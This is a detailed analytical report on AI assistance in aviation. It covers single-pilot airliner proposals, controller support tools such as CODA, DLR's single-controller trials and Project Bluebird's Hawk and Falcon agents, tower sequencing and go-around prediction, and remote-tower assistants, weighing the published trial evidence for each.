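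These results are promising for a first attempt, but there were only 17 examples of each state, and the software analysed them after the event. Continuous use is also much harder. An hour contains 1,200 three-second periods, the length that worked best for telling startle from calm, so a detector that wrongly flagged 11% of calm periods would raise more than 130 false alarms an hour. Designers could reduce these by having FOCUS respond only when the aircraft also registers something unusual, such as the autopilot disconnecting, but it would then miss shocks the aircraft's sensors do not detect.

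Training is a simpler alternative. EASA's *Startle Effect Management* reports on a trial in which 40 KLM pilots learned a short technique for recovering from startle and surprise. Pilots who applied it gathered information better after an unexpected event, and classroom teaching worked better with simulator practice than alone. Duchevet and colleagues point out that pilots find such procedures hard to apply correctly when startled, so an automatic prompt is worth trying. A trial of FOCUS should therefore compare it with this training and with no help.

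### One pilot for the whole flight

Some small commercial aircraft already fly with one pilot. Regulators accept this partly because an accident would kill fewer people, so it is not a precedent for flying a large airliner with one pilot.

An airline could train a flight attendant as a back-up pilot, but it would need one on every flight, including cargo flights, and would have to keep that person's skills current. It could also put the second pilot on the ground. If the ground pilot handles one flight throughout, the airline still needs two pilots, and they have a harder time communicating. If the ground pilot supervises several flights, they may have to take over suddenly after hours of inactivity, through a data link that must be reliable and secure. A single-pilot airliner that saved the airline money would therefore have to automate most of the second pilot's work.

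A recent dispute over small business jets shows that the conditions attached to single-pilot flying also matter. For more than 40 years, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for a crew of two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended this policy in September, citing safety concerns and "widespread non-compliance". *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two business aviation groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it. By October, the head of the FAA supported looking for an alternative. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) describes one possible route, a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design.

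The Citation case did not involve AI and is not evidence of how well an assistant would perform. But an airline could also break the conditions for replacing the second pilot with an assistant, for example by letting the lone pilot fly when the incapacitation detector was out of service. A regulator would have to check the airline's daily practice as well as the system's design.

### The dispute over crew size

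Manufacturers argue that modern airliners are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, given new systems, procedures and training. Rutten and colleagues list Airbus's aims for such an aircraft, which include detecting incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, improving support during failures and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match most of the gaps identified in the EASA study, but the manufacturers did not explain to the researchers how they would achieve them.

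Longer rest is a possible safety benefit, because a pilot who has slept may be more alert for the landing. In the A320 trial, resting pilots who were not interrupted slept for an average of 99 minutes, far longer than controlled rest allows. However, the trial gave mixed results on fatigue after the nap, and the study could not determine whether crews would be less tired overall.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that the industry wants fewer pilots and longer working hours "at zero cost", and that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. In the EASA study, Rutten and colleagues partly support its view of where the savings would come from. They expected new equipment and training costs, and no savings unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' duty time. But a commercial motive does not make a proposal unsafe, and pilots' unions have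 jobs to protect, so the evidence on cross-checking and incapacitation is a better argument for keeping two pilots than either side's motives.

FLYER reports that after the study came out, the union said the idea of single-pilot airliners had stalled for the time being. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined the pilots' campaign against the idea, "Safety Starts with 2", bringing in cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

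Manufacturers can fairly reply that the study used today's cockpit as its reference, a qualification EASA also makes. EASA plans to concentrate on a "Smart Cockpit", with functions that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. It plans to consider smaller crews only after these functions have proved beneficial in normal two-pilot flying.

The trial of AIR-DA tests more directly what an assistant can add. According to CORDIS, DLR expects the results to show how much such a system could support a pilot who flies alone for part or all of a flight. The trial can show whether AIR-DA helps pilots, but researchers would also need to test two pilots without it to find out whether it can replace the second pilot.

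Trials should also test two pilots with the assistant. An assistant that makes one pilot as safe as today's two might make two pilots safer still, and an airline that removed the second pilot would give up that extra safety. EASA's plan would provide evidence on how much a smart cockpit helps a full crew, but much less on how a lone pilot would do, because in normal flying a colleague would still be there to catch what the software missed.

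## How much of an area controller's work can be handed to AI?

Some area controllers already work alone when traffic is light, so a control room can try out software in the second controller's seat more gradually than an airline can. The work can also be split into separate tasks, from typing to keeping aircraft apart, and typing is the least controversial to hand over.

### Recording what the controller said

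A controller who clears an aircraft to a new altitude by radio often also has to enter that altitude in the computer. Speech recognition can make that entry from the controller's voice. One program turns the sound into words, and another extracts the callsign, the type of instruction and the value. The result appears beside the aircraft on the display or in its electronic flight strip, the controller's running record of the flight.

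Counting wrong words is a poor way to judge accuracy here. If the software turns "descend flight level three two zero" into "descend flight level three three zero", only one word in six is wrong, but the recorded altitude is off by 1,000 feet. If it drops a "good morning", the instruction is unaffected. Developers also count how many whole instructions the software gets right, gets wrong or rejects. Rejecting an instruction is safer than getting it wrong, because a blank field is easier to notice than a plausible wrong altitude.

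*Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026) draws on 16 sets of simulator trials with more than 200 participants, who worked as controllers or pilots. Compared with methods close to today's, the prototypes made data entry up to 15% faster, halved the errors and significantly reduced mental workload. These figures combine results for speech recognition, touch, gestures, eye tracking and other methods, so they don't show the effect of speech recognition alone. Ohneiser, who worked on the prototypes, considers them ready for operational use.

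The controller still has to check the software's entries. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, counted an average of 133 transmissions by controllers in 47 minutes of busy simulated traffic. If each contained one instruction and the software recorded 5% of them wrongly, the controller would have an error to catch about every seven minutes. A missed error can affect medium-term conflict detection, which relies on the clearances in the system. A wrong altitude could trigger a false warning or hide a real conflict.

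### Planning traffic hours ahead

In June 2026 the FAA awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for software and AI at its national Command Center, according to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*. The Command Center matches traffic to capacity across the United States. When a storm closes part of the airspace, its staff may hold flights on the ground or reroute them. The FAA introduced the tool around Washington in September.

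Planning software of this kind works out which flights should wait or take another route, often hours before they reach the sector. Controllers still separate the aircraft and issue the instructions. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace", with AI that gives controllers information but does not make operational decisions independently. He gave the example of routes around or through bad weather, and said the tools differ from the general-purpose models that have caused wider concern.

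Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, puts the cost of the FAA's efficiency drive at $875 million and reports criticism that it will not solve bigger problems with air traffic control. Better planning doesn't train controllers or replace old radars. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about using the tool at Washington's airports. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries by early October. Rose reports in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the company's chief executive has also tried to calm public anxiety by explaining how the software works.

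Duffy's assurance is reasonable as far as separation goes, but a plan can affect safety even if the software gives pilots no instructions. Suppose the software underestimates a storm and its plan sends 40 flights an hour through a sector whose controllers can handle 35. The controllers would then have to slow the flow themselves when they have the least time to do it. Planning errors usually develop slowly enough for people to correct them, so planning is a sensible place to start. Conversations with officials cannot establish whether the tool works. Comparing delays and overloaded sectors with those on days of similar traffic and weather would provide much better evidence.

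### Advice on a conflict

Software has more influence over separation when it proposes how to resolve a conflict, even if the controller decides. The JARVIS project tested such proposals with eight en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. Over three days they worked with conflict detection alone, with detection plus advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and with detection plus advice based on expert judgement. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that the organisers considered it too early to give even provisional results.

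The design is better than most because it can separate the value of having advice from the value of machine learning. If both kinds of advice help equally, a developer could choose the one that is easier to inspect. Advice learned from controllers may better fit how they work, but a model trained this way can also reproduce their bad habits.

### One controller instead of two

Hunger and colleagues, at the German research centre DLR, tested whether one controller with better tools could do the work of an executive and a planner. Seven controllers from Germany and Austria took part in autumn 2023. Six worked in pairs, and the seventh worked with an air traffic expert. They controlled a simulated sector high over north-west Germany, first in a pair with standard equipment and then alone with six extra tools.

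Each participant in the trial worked under two staffing arrangements, each with traffic at 40% and at 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the most it may normally take. The researchers went no higher than 80% because the participants did not know the sector.

One tool highlighted conflicts expected within five minutes. Another automatically accepted conflict-free requests from neighbouring sectors, and a third generated a new route when the controller asked for one. The others showed upcoming exit conditions and traffic density, or gave sound cues. DLR eventually wants an AI "team partner" in the second seat, but this trial tested only a set of support tools, an intermediate step towards that goal.

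| Average per 47-minute run | Pair, 40% traffic | Alone, 40% traffic | Pair, 80% traffic | Alone, 80% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of separation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Share of time spent talking to pilots | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong altitude | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |

All seven breaches of separation happened to pairs, six of them in heavy traffic. The difference was not statistically significant. The rates were also far higher than in real operations, because the researchers staged problems such as wrong readbacks and had the simulated pilots and neighbouring controllers leave mistakes uncorrected.

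The lone controllers had extra tools and could send basic instructions to every aircraft by data link, while the pairs relied on voice, so the results don't show that one controller is safer than two. The study didn't test pairs with the new equipment, who might have done as well as the lone controllers, or better.

Simulated pilots also answered data link messages about as quickly as by voice, whereas Hunger and colleagues give two minutes as the usual response time today. In the earlier example of two converging airliners, a two-minute response would double the notice needed for a descent, from 90 seconds to three minutes. Controllers would still need the radio for urgent instructions.

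The evidence is mixed on whether controllers have a higher workload when they work alone. Controllers working alone took an average of 6.6 seconds to answer a regular on-screen question about their workload, compared with 8.3 seconds for those in pairs. This suggests that lone controllers had more attention to spare, although those in pairs may have been slower because they were talking to each other. The two groups' workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, did not differ significantly, but a companion paper on the same trial found that controllers felt a higher workload when alone. A service deciding whether to staff sectors this way shouldn't dismiss that finding because of the faster response times.

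In light traffic, lone controllers let more aircraft leave at the wrong altitude, but the difference was again not significant, and a software fault had reduced the number of usable runs. Hunger and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because the tools did not highlight exit altitudes and there was no planner, who might have caught the mistake.

The paper estimates the staffing benefit with a short calculation. If two controllers can handle 60 aircraft an hour and one with the tools can handle 48, the number per controller rises from 30 to 48, or by 60%. But the same paper cites an assumption from earlier research that adding a second controller raises capacity by only 60%. If so, one controller without the tools could already handle 37.5 aircraft an hour (60 divided by 1.6), and the tools would raise that by 28% rather than 60%.

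The staged problems did not include a failure of the conflict highlighting. People who rely on highlighting are prone to miss such a failure, and it is the one a second controller would be best placed to catch. Hunger and colleagues recommend further trials in abnormal conditions, and point out that the high workload of a controller working alone contributed to the Überlingen collision.

### Taking over tasks as workload rises

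CODA's designers wanted software to help only when the controller needs it. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) set out three modes in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. In "Manual", the assistant monitors and informs. In "Proactive-Light", it offers to take a task and waits for approval (management by consent). In "Proactive-Strong", it takes the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto (management by exception).

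The mode depends on traffic, pending tasks and the controller's mental state, which the system estimates from measurements such as brain activity and heart rate. The system scores each factor from 1 (low need for support) to 3 (high need), once for the present and once for the near future. It then takes a weighted average of each factor's two scores, and the highest of the three averages determines the mode.

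Suppose the assistant averages the current and future traffic levels, offers help when the average reaches 2.3 and takes over at 2.7 (both thresholds are illustrative). If traffic is medium now (2) and will soon be high (3), the average is 2.5, so the assistant offers help. If traffic is already high and will stay high, the average is 3, so the assistant takes over. To prevent constant switching, it steps back only when the average has fallen to a lower threshold and a minimum time has passed.

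The assistant cannot use its strongest mode if the estimate of the controller's mental state is unreliable, which is a sensible precaution. But because only the highest result counts, heavy traffic alone can trigger a takeover even when the sensors reliably indicate that the controller is coping well. A controller who is busy but in command of the situation might not want the help.

Veyrié and colleagues restrict the assistant to non-critical tasks, such as preparing a handover to the next sector or assigning a standard arrival route. The controller still detects and resolves conflicts. The boundary depends on an instruction's purpose as well as its type. Slowing an aircraft to smooth the flow of traffic may be suitable for the assistant, but slowing the same aircraft to keep it behind another is not. Software without information about the controller's plan can easily misjudge whether an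 instruction is suitable. For example, the controller may be delaying a routine instruction to keep an option open.

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the French aviation university ENAC, helped to define these limits in three workshops. Their requirements were practical:

- Five seconds is far too short for a veto. Ten would be better, and 15 better still.
- The controller should be able to take a task back until the assistant has started it.
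- The display should show changes of mode several minutes ahead, since controllers are already planning that far in advance.
- A simple fatigue warning is enough. Constant detail about one's own mental state is distracting.
- The assistant should mark whatever it has changed, ideally on the radar display.

The controllers also didn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work, and advised using it in moderation so they would keep their skills. These warnings come from people who know the job, but only two controllers attended the final workshop, where the comments on the veto came up. Their preferred 10 to 15 seconds is a starting point for trials and may not suit every task.

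Four controllers had already tested CODA in a simulator in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that the team divided whole flights between the controller and the AI because of technical constraints. The trial therefore did not test the task-by-task arrangement in the later paper. Depending on the setting, the controller either approved each transfer or could take flights back after the system had assigned them. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another, and had two sudden peaks in a third.

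There were fewer conflicts at busy times, and stress and fatigue fell. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the flights the AI was managing. The number of flights handled did not measurably increase either. CODA's own summary lists workload among the improvements, but Bonelli's more detailed account is the better guide. Either way, four participants are too few to establish whether workload changed.

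The workload result points to a basic difficulty with handing over whole flights. The easiest flights to delegate are those that meet no other traffic, but they need little work, so delegating them saves almost none if the controller remains responsible for them and has to monitor them. Delegating a climbing aircraft with several others in its way would save far more work, but it means trusting the software to keep them safely apart.

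### Software that controls the traffic

Project Bluebird is building software to do an area controller's work in simulation. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that research has often simplified the job until it no longer resembles real control. They therefore tested two programs, or "agents", on the syllabus NATS uses to train new controllers.

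Human trainees spend five months on this first course, which covers a fictional sector called Medway. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises before taking an assessment they have not seen. Bluebird reproduced the exercises in its own simulator, so developers could use the practice ones freely while the assessment exercises were hidden from the agents.

The assessment has three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each exercise, writes a report and grades each area of competence as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considers all the reports and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory in each area. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error may be acceptable, but a repeated flaw in technique may not. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every area.

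The test covered four of the six areas: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It left out radio communication because the agents sent instructions directly through the software. It also left out human factors, which for a trainee include resilience after a mistake.

Instructors might disagree about what good controlling looks like, especially when a machine is doing it, so at least seven of them independently graded each of 19 runs by trainees and agents. Two standard measures of agreement came to 0.59 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. This was well above chance, and instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded people. Instructors could still disagree on a borderline case, which is a reason to have an assessor weigh the written evidence.

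#### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules handles safety and conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising altitude. Falcon treats the whole sector as an optimisation problem. It repeatedly adjusts the planned routes and altitudes to search for an efficient solution that meets its safety and exit requirements.

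Neither agent learned its behaviour from examples, so a program like Hawk would have no level under EASA's Issue 2.

| Agent and test | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In January, Hawk let three aircraft miss the altitudes agreed with the next sector. One missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. The assessor also found its plans short-sighted. Its developers changed the rules so that Hawk would identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft met its agreed exit altitude.

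Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its developers had made the exit conditions a requirement of every solution. Its routes were efficient but less like the techniques that instructors teach. An unfamiliar method is a fair reason to mark software down, even if the method works, because a controller who has to take over in a hurry needs to recognise the plan it was following.

Hawk has made real progress, but some of the improvement may be specific to the exercises used to assess it. Carvell and colleagues describe a single set of three exercises, and the developers had detailed feedback from January to work with. Each round also covered only 90 minutes of traffic, at the level of a trainee's first course.

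#### Keeping aircraft apart is not enough

Neither agent lost separation, but Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and failed six times to "ensure" separation. The assessor criticised Falcon for the same kind of failure. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if nobody says anything more.

Suppose one airliner is level at 35,000 feet and another is climbing from 31,000 to 37,000. Their tracks cross, and in four minutes they will be less than five nautical miles apart. If the climbing aircraft gains 2,000 feet per minute, it will reach 36,000 feet in two and a half minutes, safely above the first. A controller could clear it straight to 37,000 feet, and on most days the two would pass safely.

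But suppose the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute. After four minutes it will be at 35,000 feet, level with the other airliner. The controller would have to notice the slow climb in time to intervene, and couldn't intervene if the radio failed.

To ensure separation, the controller first clears the second aircraft only to 34,000 feet, so that it stops 1,000 feet below the other however fast it climbs. The controller clears it for the rest of the climb once the two have passed. This requires an extra instruction and keeps the aircraft low for a little longer. A simulation that only counted breaches of separation would score both clearances the same whenever the fast climb kept the aircraft separated.

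This matters for the other trials too, because DLR's main safety measure was the number of breaches, and Hawk and Falcon would have scored perfectly on it. The lone controllers were trained professionals and may well have used safe techniques, but a count of zero breaches does not show that they did.

#### Newer agents

Bluebird's researchers have since developed more agents. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) count five mature ones so far, including some that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. That is fair going by the number of areas of competence it passed, but the other areas depend on the one it failed.

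*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mallard that is designed to address this weakness. Before issuing an instruction, Mallard is meant to simulate the outcome under different winds and pilot response times. It also simulates 15 minutes in which communication fails and every aircraft continues with its last clearance. If two aircraft would come too close, Mallard looks for another plan. In the example above, this check should reject the direct climb to 37,000 feet if the simulation includes a slow enough climb.

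Kent and colleagues assume that aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes, which makes the calculation manageable. Mallard chooses among lanes, altitudes and speeds rather than considering every possible heading. It has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and controllers who reviewed its reasoning found it similar to their own. Resolving conflicts would be much harder in airspace without such lanes.

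EUROCONTROL is developing ARGOS, which Carvell and colleagues regard as the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions. It is still a prototype and relies more on hand-designed problem-solving rules than on recent AI techniques.

### What can controllers delegate now?

Software is ready to record spoken instructions under supervision, provided that controllers can quickly spot and correct wrong entries. It can also reasonably plan traffic, as long as planners approve the result and controllers can restrict the flow into an overloaded sector. Routine tasks such as preparing handovers could come next. For these, it is better at first for software to ask before taking over, because the controller keeps the task if the request goes unanswered. The evidence from CODA is too limited to justify automatic takeover, particularly when it is based on an estimate of the controller's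 mental state.

The case for removing the second controller is weaker. DLR's results justify a larger trial, but an air traffic service would need fast data links on nearly all aircraft and a tested way of coping when the tools fail before it removed that controller. Until then, it could give the same tools to existing pairs of controllers.

Nobody should yet hand separation itself to AI in live traffic. The immediate obstacle is technical. An agent has to give clearances that remain safe when an aircraft climbs slowly or a pilot doesn't answer, and Hawk could not do this consistently even on a trainee's exercises. Real sectors also have radio failures, aircraft that enter without permission, and pilots who misunderstand instructions.

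The second obstacle is proving that the software is safe enough, and better software would not remove it. Pepper and colleagues note that regulators have published general principles for machine learning in air traffic management, but no detailed standards for learned models or for the simulators used to test them. It is also unclear whether a regulator should assess an agent and its simulator separately or together. This question is pressing for Mallard, because an error in the simulator could make a dangerous clearance look safe.

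## What should assistants do in airport towers and remote towers?

An airliner on final approach at 140 knots covers a nautical mile about every 26 seconds, so arrivals spaced five or six miles apart are a little over two minutes apart. In that time one aircraft has to land and leave the runway, and another has to line up and take off. Tower controllers work mostly by sight, and reading an assistant's output takes their eyes off the runway.

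### Putting aircraft in order

HAIKU's tower prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), proposes the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Its developers designed it for the tower at Alicante in Spain. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe how it works:

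1. ISA receives every aircraft's position, track and airspeed each second, along with its type, parking stand, clearances and any departure slot.
2. A trained model estimates how many seconds remain until each arrival lands.
3. An optimiser combines these estimates with taxi and pushback times, and searches for the order in which the last aircraft finishes with the runway as early as possible. Controllers at Alicante helped to set its constraints.
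4. A magenta number on each electronic flight strip shows that aircraft's place in the order.
5. If an arrival changes speed or a departure starts its engines, ISA recalculates and updates the numbers.

Suppose a departure can enter the runway in 60 seconds and needs another 60 to get airborne. If the next arrival is 150 seconds away, the departure can go first. If the arrival speeds up and is only 110 seconds away, the gap is too short, and ISA puts the arrival first.

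*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes ISA as based on a neural network, whereas Venditti and colleagues say it uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In their account, the trained model estimates only the arrival times, and engineers can inspect the rules that turn those times into an order. The order still depends on the estimates, and in the example a 40-second error would be enough to put the wrong aircraft first.

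Controllers can ask for reasons in stages. Hovering over a number shows the expected time on the runway and the main reason for any change, which should take less than ten seconds to take in. Clicking shows the data behind the change, which may take up to a minute to take in. Controllers told the designers that at busy times they might want only the order and a brief reason.

### Does silence count as approval?

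*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that ISA's changes take effect unless the controller vetoes them within "a certain short period of time", but gives no exact limit. Venditti and colleagues describe ISA as making recommendations and do not mention a timer. There appears to be no published test of the timed change.

Results for ISA as a whole are also hard to find. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that by February 2024 HAIKU had completed a first round of validation for all six use cases and had separately validated ISA's explanations, but it gives no figures. Venditti and colleagues describe early sessions with simple mock-ups and plans for a final one with a more realistic prototype, but they don't report how many controllers took part, their workload ratings or how accurate the arrival times were. *Development of a Holistic Assessment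 Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) uses ISA to illustrate a method for assessing AI systems, and describes the resulting insights as necessarily qualitative because such systems are still in research and development. The case for ISA is therefore based more on its design than on measured benefits.

A busy controller could find it hard to veto a change before the timer runs out. To object, the controller has to look away from the runway, notice that a number has changed, understand why, compare the new order with the traffic and reject it. The controllers in CODA's workshops wanted 10 to 15 seconds for a veto, but reading ISA's short explanation could use up most of that. If the time runs out, the lack of a veto doesn't show whether the controller agreed or was talking to a pilot. Controllers also said they would probably use ISA when their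 workload was high, partly to avoid losing their skills, but they would then have the least time to use the veto.

The harm an unnoticed change could do depends on who acts on it. Changing the number on a strip does not by itself move an aircraft, because the tower controller still has to clear each one to land or take off. The risk is greater if a ground controller sends departures to the runway in ISA's new order while the tower controller is still working to the old one. A sensible compromise would be to let ISA reorder aircraft that are several minutes away, but freeze the order of those about to use the runway unless the controller approves a change. A trial could stage a wrong swap while each controller is dealing with another problem, then count how many notice before the timer runs out.

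### Predicting a go-around

A go-around disrupts the planned order. About three approaches in 1,000 end in one, and the crew may be too busy flying to tell the controller immediately. If another aircraft has just taken off and the two routes conflict, the controller has to separate them quickly, because the aircraft going around can soon catch up with the departure and may fly into its wake.

The European project SafeOPS tried to give tower controllers advance warning, using a model trained on nearly two years of flight and weather data from two large airports. In *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022) report how well the model performed on recorded flights and what controllers could do with its warnings. The figures below are for one of the airports.

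| Arrival's distance from the runway | Go-arounds predicted | Warnings that were correct | What the controller could do | Cost of a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 8% | 91% | Keep the next departure off the runway | The departure misses its gap |
| 4 nautical miles | 21% | 87% | Hold the departure on the runway and send the arrival around | An aircraft that would have landed has to go around |
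| 2 nautical miles | 34% | 88% | Brief the arriving crew on a different route, since the departure is already taking off | Almost none |

An earlier warning gives the controller more options, but the model predicts fewer go-arounds that early. Its developers made it cautious about issuing warnings because controllers wanted few false ones. Controllers were less concerned about go-arounds the model fails to predict, since these leave them no worse off than they are today.

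#### What to do with a probability

The figures for four miles imply about 285 go-arounds in 100,000 approaches at this airport. The model would predict 60 of them and give nine false warnings. A controller who receives a warning should first check whether a departure is in the way. If there is none, the controller can watch the arrival more closely. If there is one, holding it back would be right about seven times as often as it would be needless.

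That ratio is uncertain. The published percentages match a test on 129 go-arounds, with 27 correct warnings out of 31 at four miles. With so few warnings, the true share of correct ones could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. Beller and colleagues recommend estimating the cost of lost capacity next. An airport would need that estimate before deciding whether the trade is worthwhile.

When the model gives no warning, a go-around is only slightly less likely than usual. Without the model, the chance of a go-around is about 2.8 in 1,000. If the model gives no warning at four miles, the chance falls to about 2.3 in 1,000. Beller and colleagues therefore insist that controllers must not treat the absence of a warning as a prediction that the aircraft will land. Controllers could find this hard to keep up. At an airport with 500 landings a day, the model would give one warning about every three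 days across all shifts, so controllers would see no warning nearly all the time and get little practice in responding to one.

False go-around warnings can also be hard to detect, because the controller's response can make them come true. If the controller holds a departure on the runway, the arrival has to go around whether or not the model was right. An airport that counted such cases as successes would overestimate the model's accuracy, and developers who retrained the model on those records would repeat the error in the next version.

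#### What the simulations found

In four workshops, five controllers used a simplified radar display on an office computer and described how they would handle each situation with and without a prediction. In the two go-arounds without a prediction, the aircraft came within 2.1 and 2.6 nautical miles of each other at similar heights, less than the required three miles. With a correct warning at four or six miles, the aircraft stayed properly separated and the controller did not have to intervene urgently. A warning at two miles made no measurable difference, because the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance.

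False warnings led to the loss of a landing at four miles and a departure gap at six. At four miles, they also gave the controller more coordination to do. None of the false warnings brought aircraft too close together.

The controllers knew in advance whether each aircraft would go around, so the exercise shows what a warning can achieve if the controller believes it and acts in time, but not how often controllers would do so. The exercise also assumed dense traffic and poor visibility. The controllers said visibility is that poor only 20–25% of the time at this airport. In better weather, they would separate the aircraft by eye, work as they do now and use the prediction only as background information.

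### Watching the airfield through cameras

In a remote tower, software can analyse the same video that the controller watches. TRUSTY, another European project, studied how far controllers trust such software. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes the project's last trial, held in March 2025, in which 17 controllers each looked after two simulated airfields. At Toulouse-Blagnac they directed aircraft by radio from pushback to take-off. At Muret-Lherm they only supervised and did not talk to the pilots, while AI picked out events from video and sound.

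This is a realistic way to divide a controller's attention. But ENAC says the trial aimed to understand how people interact with AI and did not measure the controllers' performance. ENAC had not published results when it described the trial. Finding that controllers trusted the detector would be of limited use by itself, because they can trust it even when it has just missed a vehicle on the runway. To learn whether the arrangement is safe, researchers would need to stage such misses and count how many the controllers catch.

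Larger airports have tried similar technology. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that a system called Aimee helped manage ground traffic and clearances in tests at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi airport. The article suggests that controllers in digital towers would no longer need to keep scanning in all directions, and that software could track aircraft hidden by cloud.

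Better detection in cloud would clearly help. It would be riskier for controllers to stop scanning for themselves, because people who rely on highlighting tend to miss what it leaves out. Checking the runway before each clearance takes only a few seconds, and if the controller looks before consulting the detector, the detector provides a second check.

### One controller, several airports

Sharing a controller between small airports can reduce costs that might otherwise help force them to close. *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, by Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues, reports that air traffic control makes up a significant part of the cost of flying to sparsely served regions in Sweden.

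In November 2017, seven Hungarian controllers each ran three airports at once in a simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, with up to 30 movements an hour in total, as International Airport Review's *three airport remote tower control test successful* reports. The organisers concluded that the concept was feasible. One controller enjoyed the experience but thought the concept would need "intensive technical development" and work on procedures and the law, according to International Airport Review's *Three airport remote tower validation successful*. As remote-tower.eu's *2nd successful Multiple Remote Tower validation for three airports* reports, controllers in a second three-airport trial worked in pairs so that one could observe the other's safety and workload, and the organisers still planned to try more demanding situations.

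The total number of movements is a poor guide to how often two airports need attention at the same time. Suppose each movement occupies the controller for three minutes and the airports' timetables are unrelated. If two airports each handle four movements an hour, both would need the controller at once for about 2.4 minutes an hour. At ten movements each, the overlap would rise to 15 minutes. With a third airport at the same rate, at least two would need attention for half of every hour. Controllers can reduce the overlap by spacing out the traffic, but this makes some aircraft wait.

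Holding an arrival in the air is the simplest remedy. It works for a flight that is still some distance away, but not for one that is already going around while a vehicle blocks the runway at the other airport.

A remote tower centre can also pass one of the airports to another controller. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* describes planning tools that help supervisors move airports between workstations as traffic changes. But the second controller must be qualified for that airport, and Meier, Finke and colleagues write in *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support* that schemes for qualifying controllers more flexibly are less advanced for remote towers than for upper airspace. The second controller also needs time to understand the traffic, so a supervisor has to arrange the transfer before traffic gets busy.

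#### An assistant for the quiet airport

Lundin Palmerius and colleagues studied a third option, a digital tower assistant called DiTA. It handles one simple arrival or departure at the quiet airport while the controller concentrates on the busy one. The controller approves a plan in advance, including the route and how far the aircraft may stray from it. DiTA then sends each expected clearance at the right moment. If the aircraft drifts too far, DiTA asks the pilot to return to the route. If it drifts further, DiTA tries to put the aircraft into a holding pattern and notifies the controller.

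Five experienced Swedish controllers tried DiTA in a two-airport simulator, with a person behind the scenes playing the part of the software. About nine minutes into the first scenario, a flight approached the quiet airport and a sound prompted the controller to activate DiTA or handle the flight personally. All five chose DiTA, but some needed several reminders. In the second scenario, DiTA reported an object on the runway and sent the flight to wait. The controllers could have taken over at any point, but all let DiTA manage the approach up to the final landing clearance.

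The late responses suggest that DiTA needs a safe default for unanswered requests. For instance, the flight could hold outside the airport's airspace until the controller replies.

Two designers then analysed the interviews separately. Both concluded that DiTA should follow fixed procedures, and one wrote that it should definitely not be an AI. The controllers wanted it to be predictable and to report its progress, and did not want it to solve problems creatively. They found little use for the many graphs on its display, and some found its sounds hard to hear while talking to pilots at the other airport.

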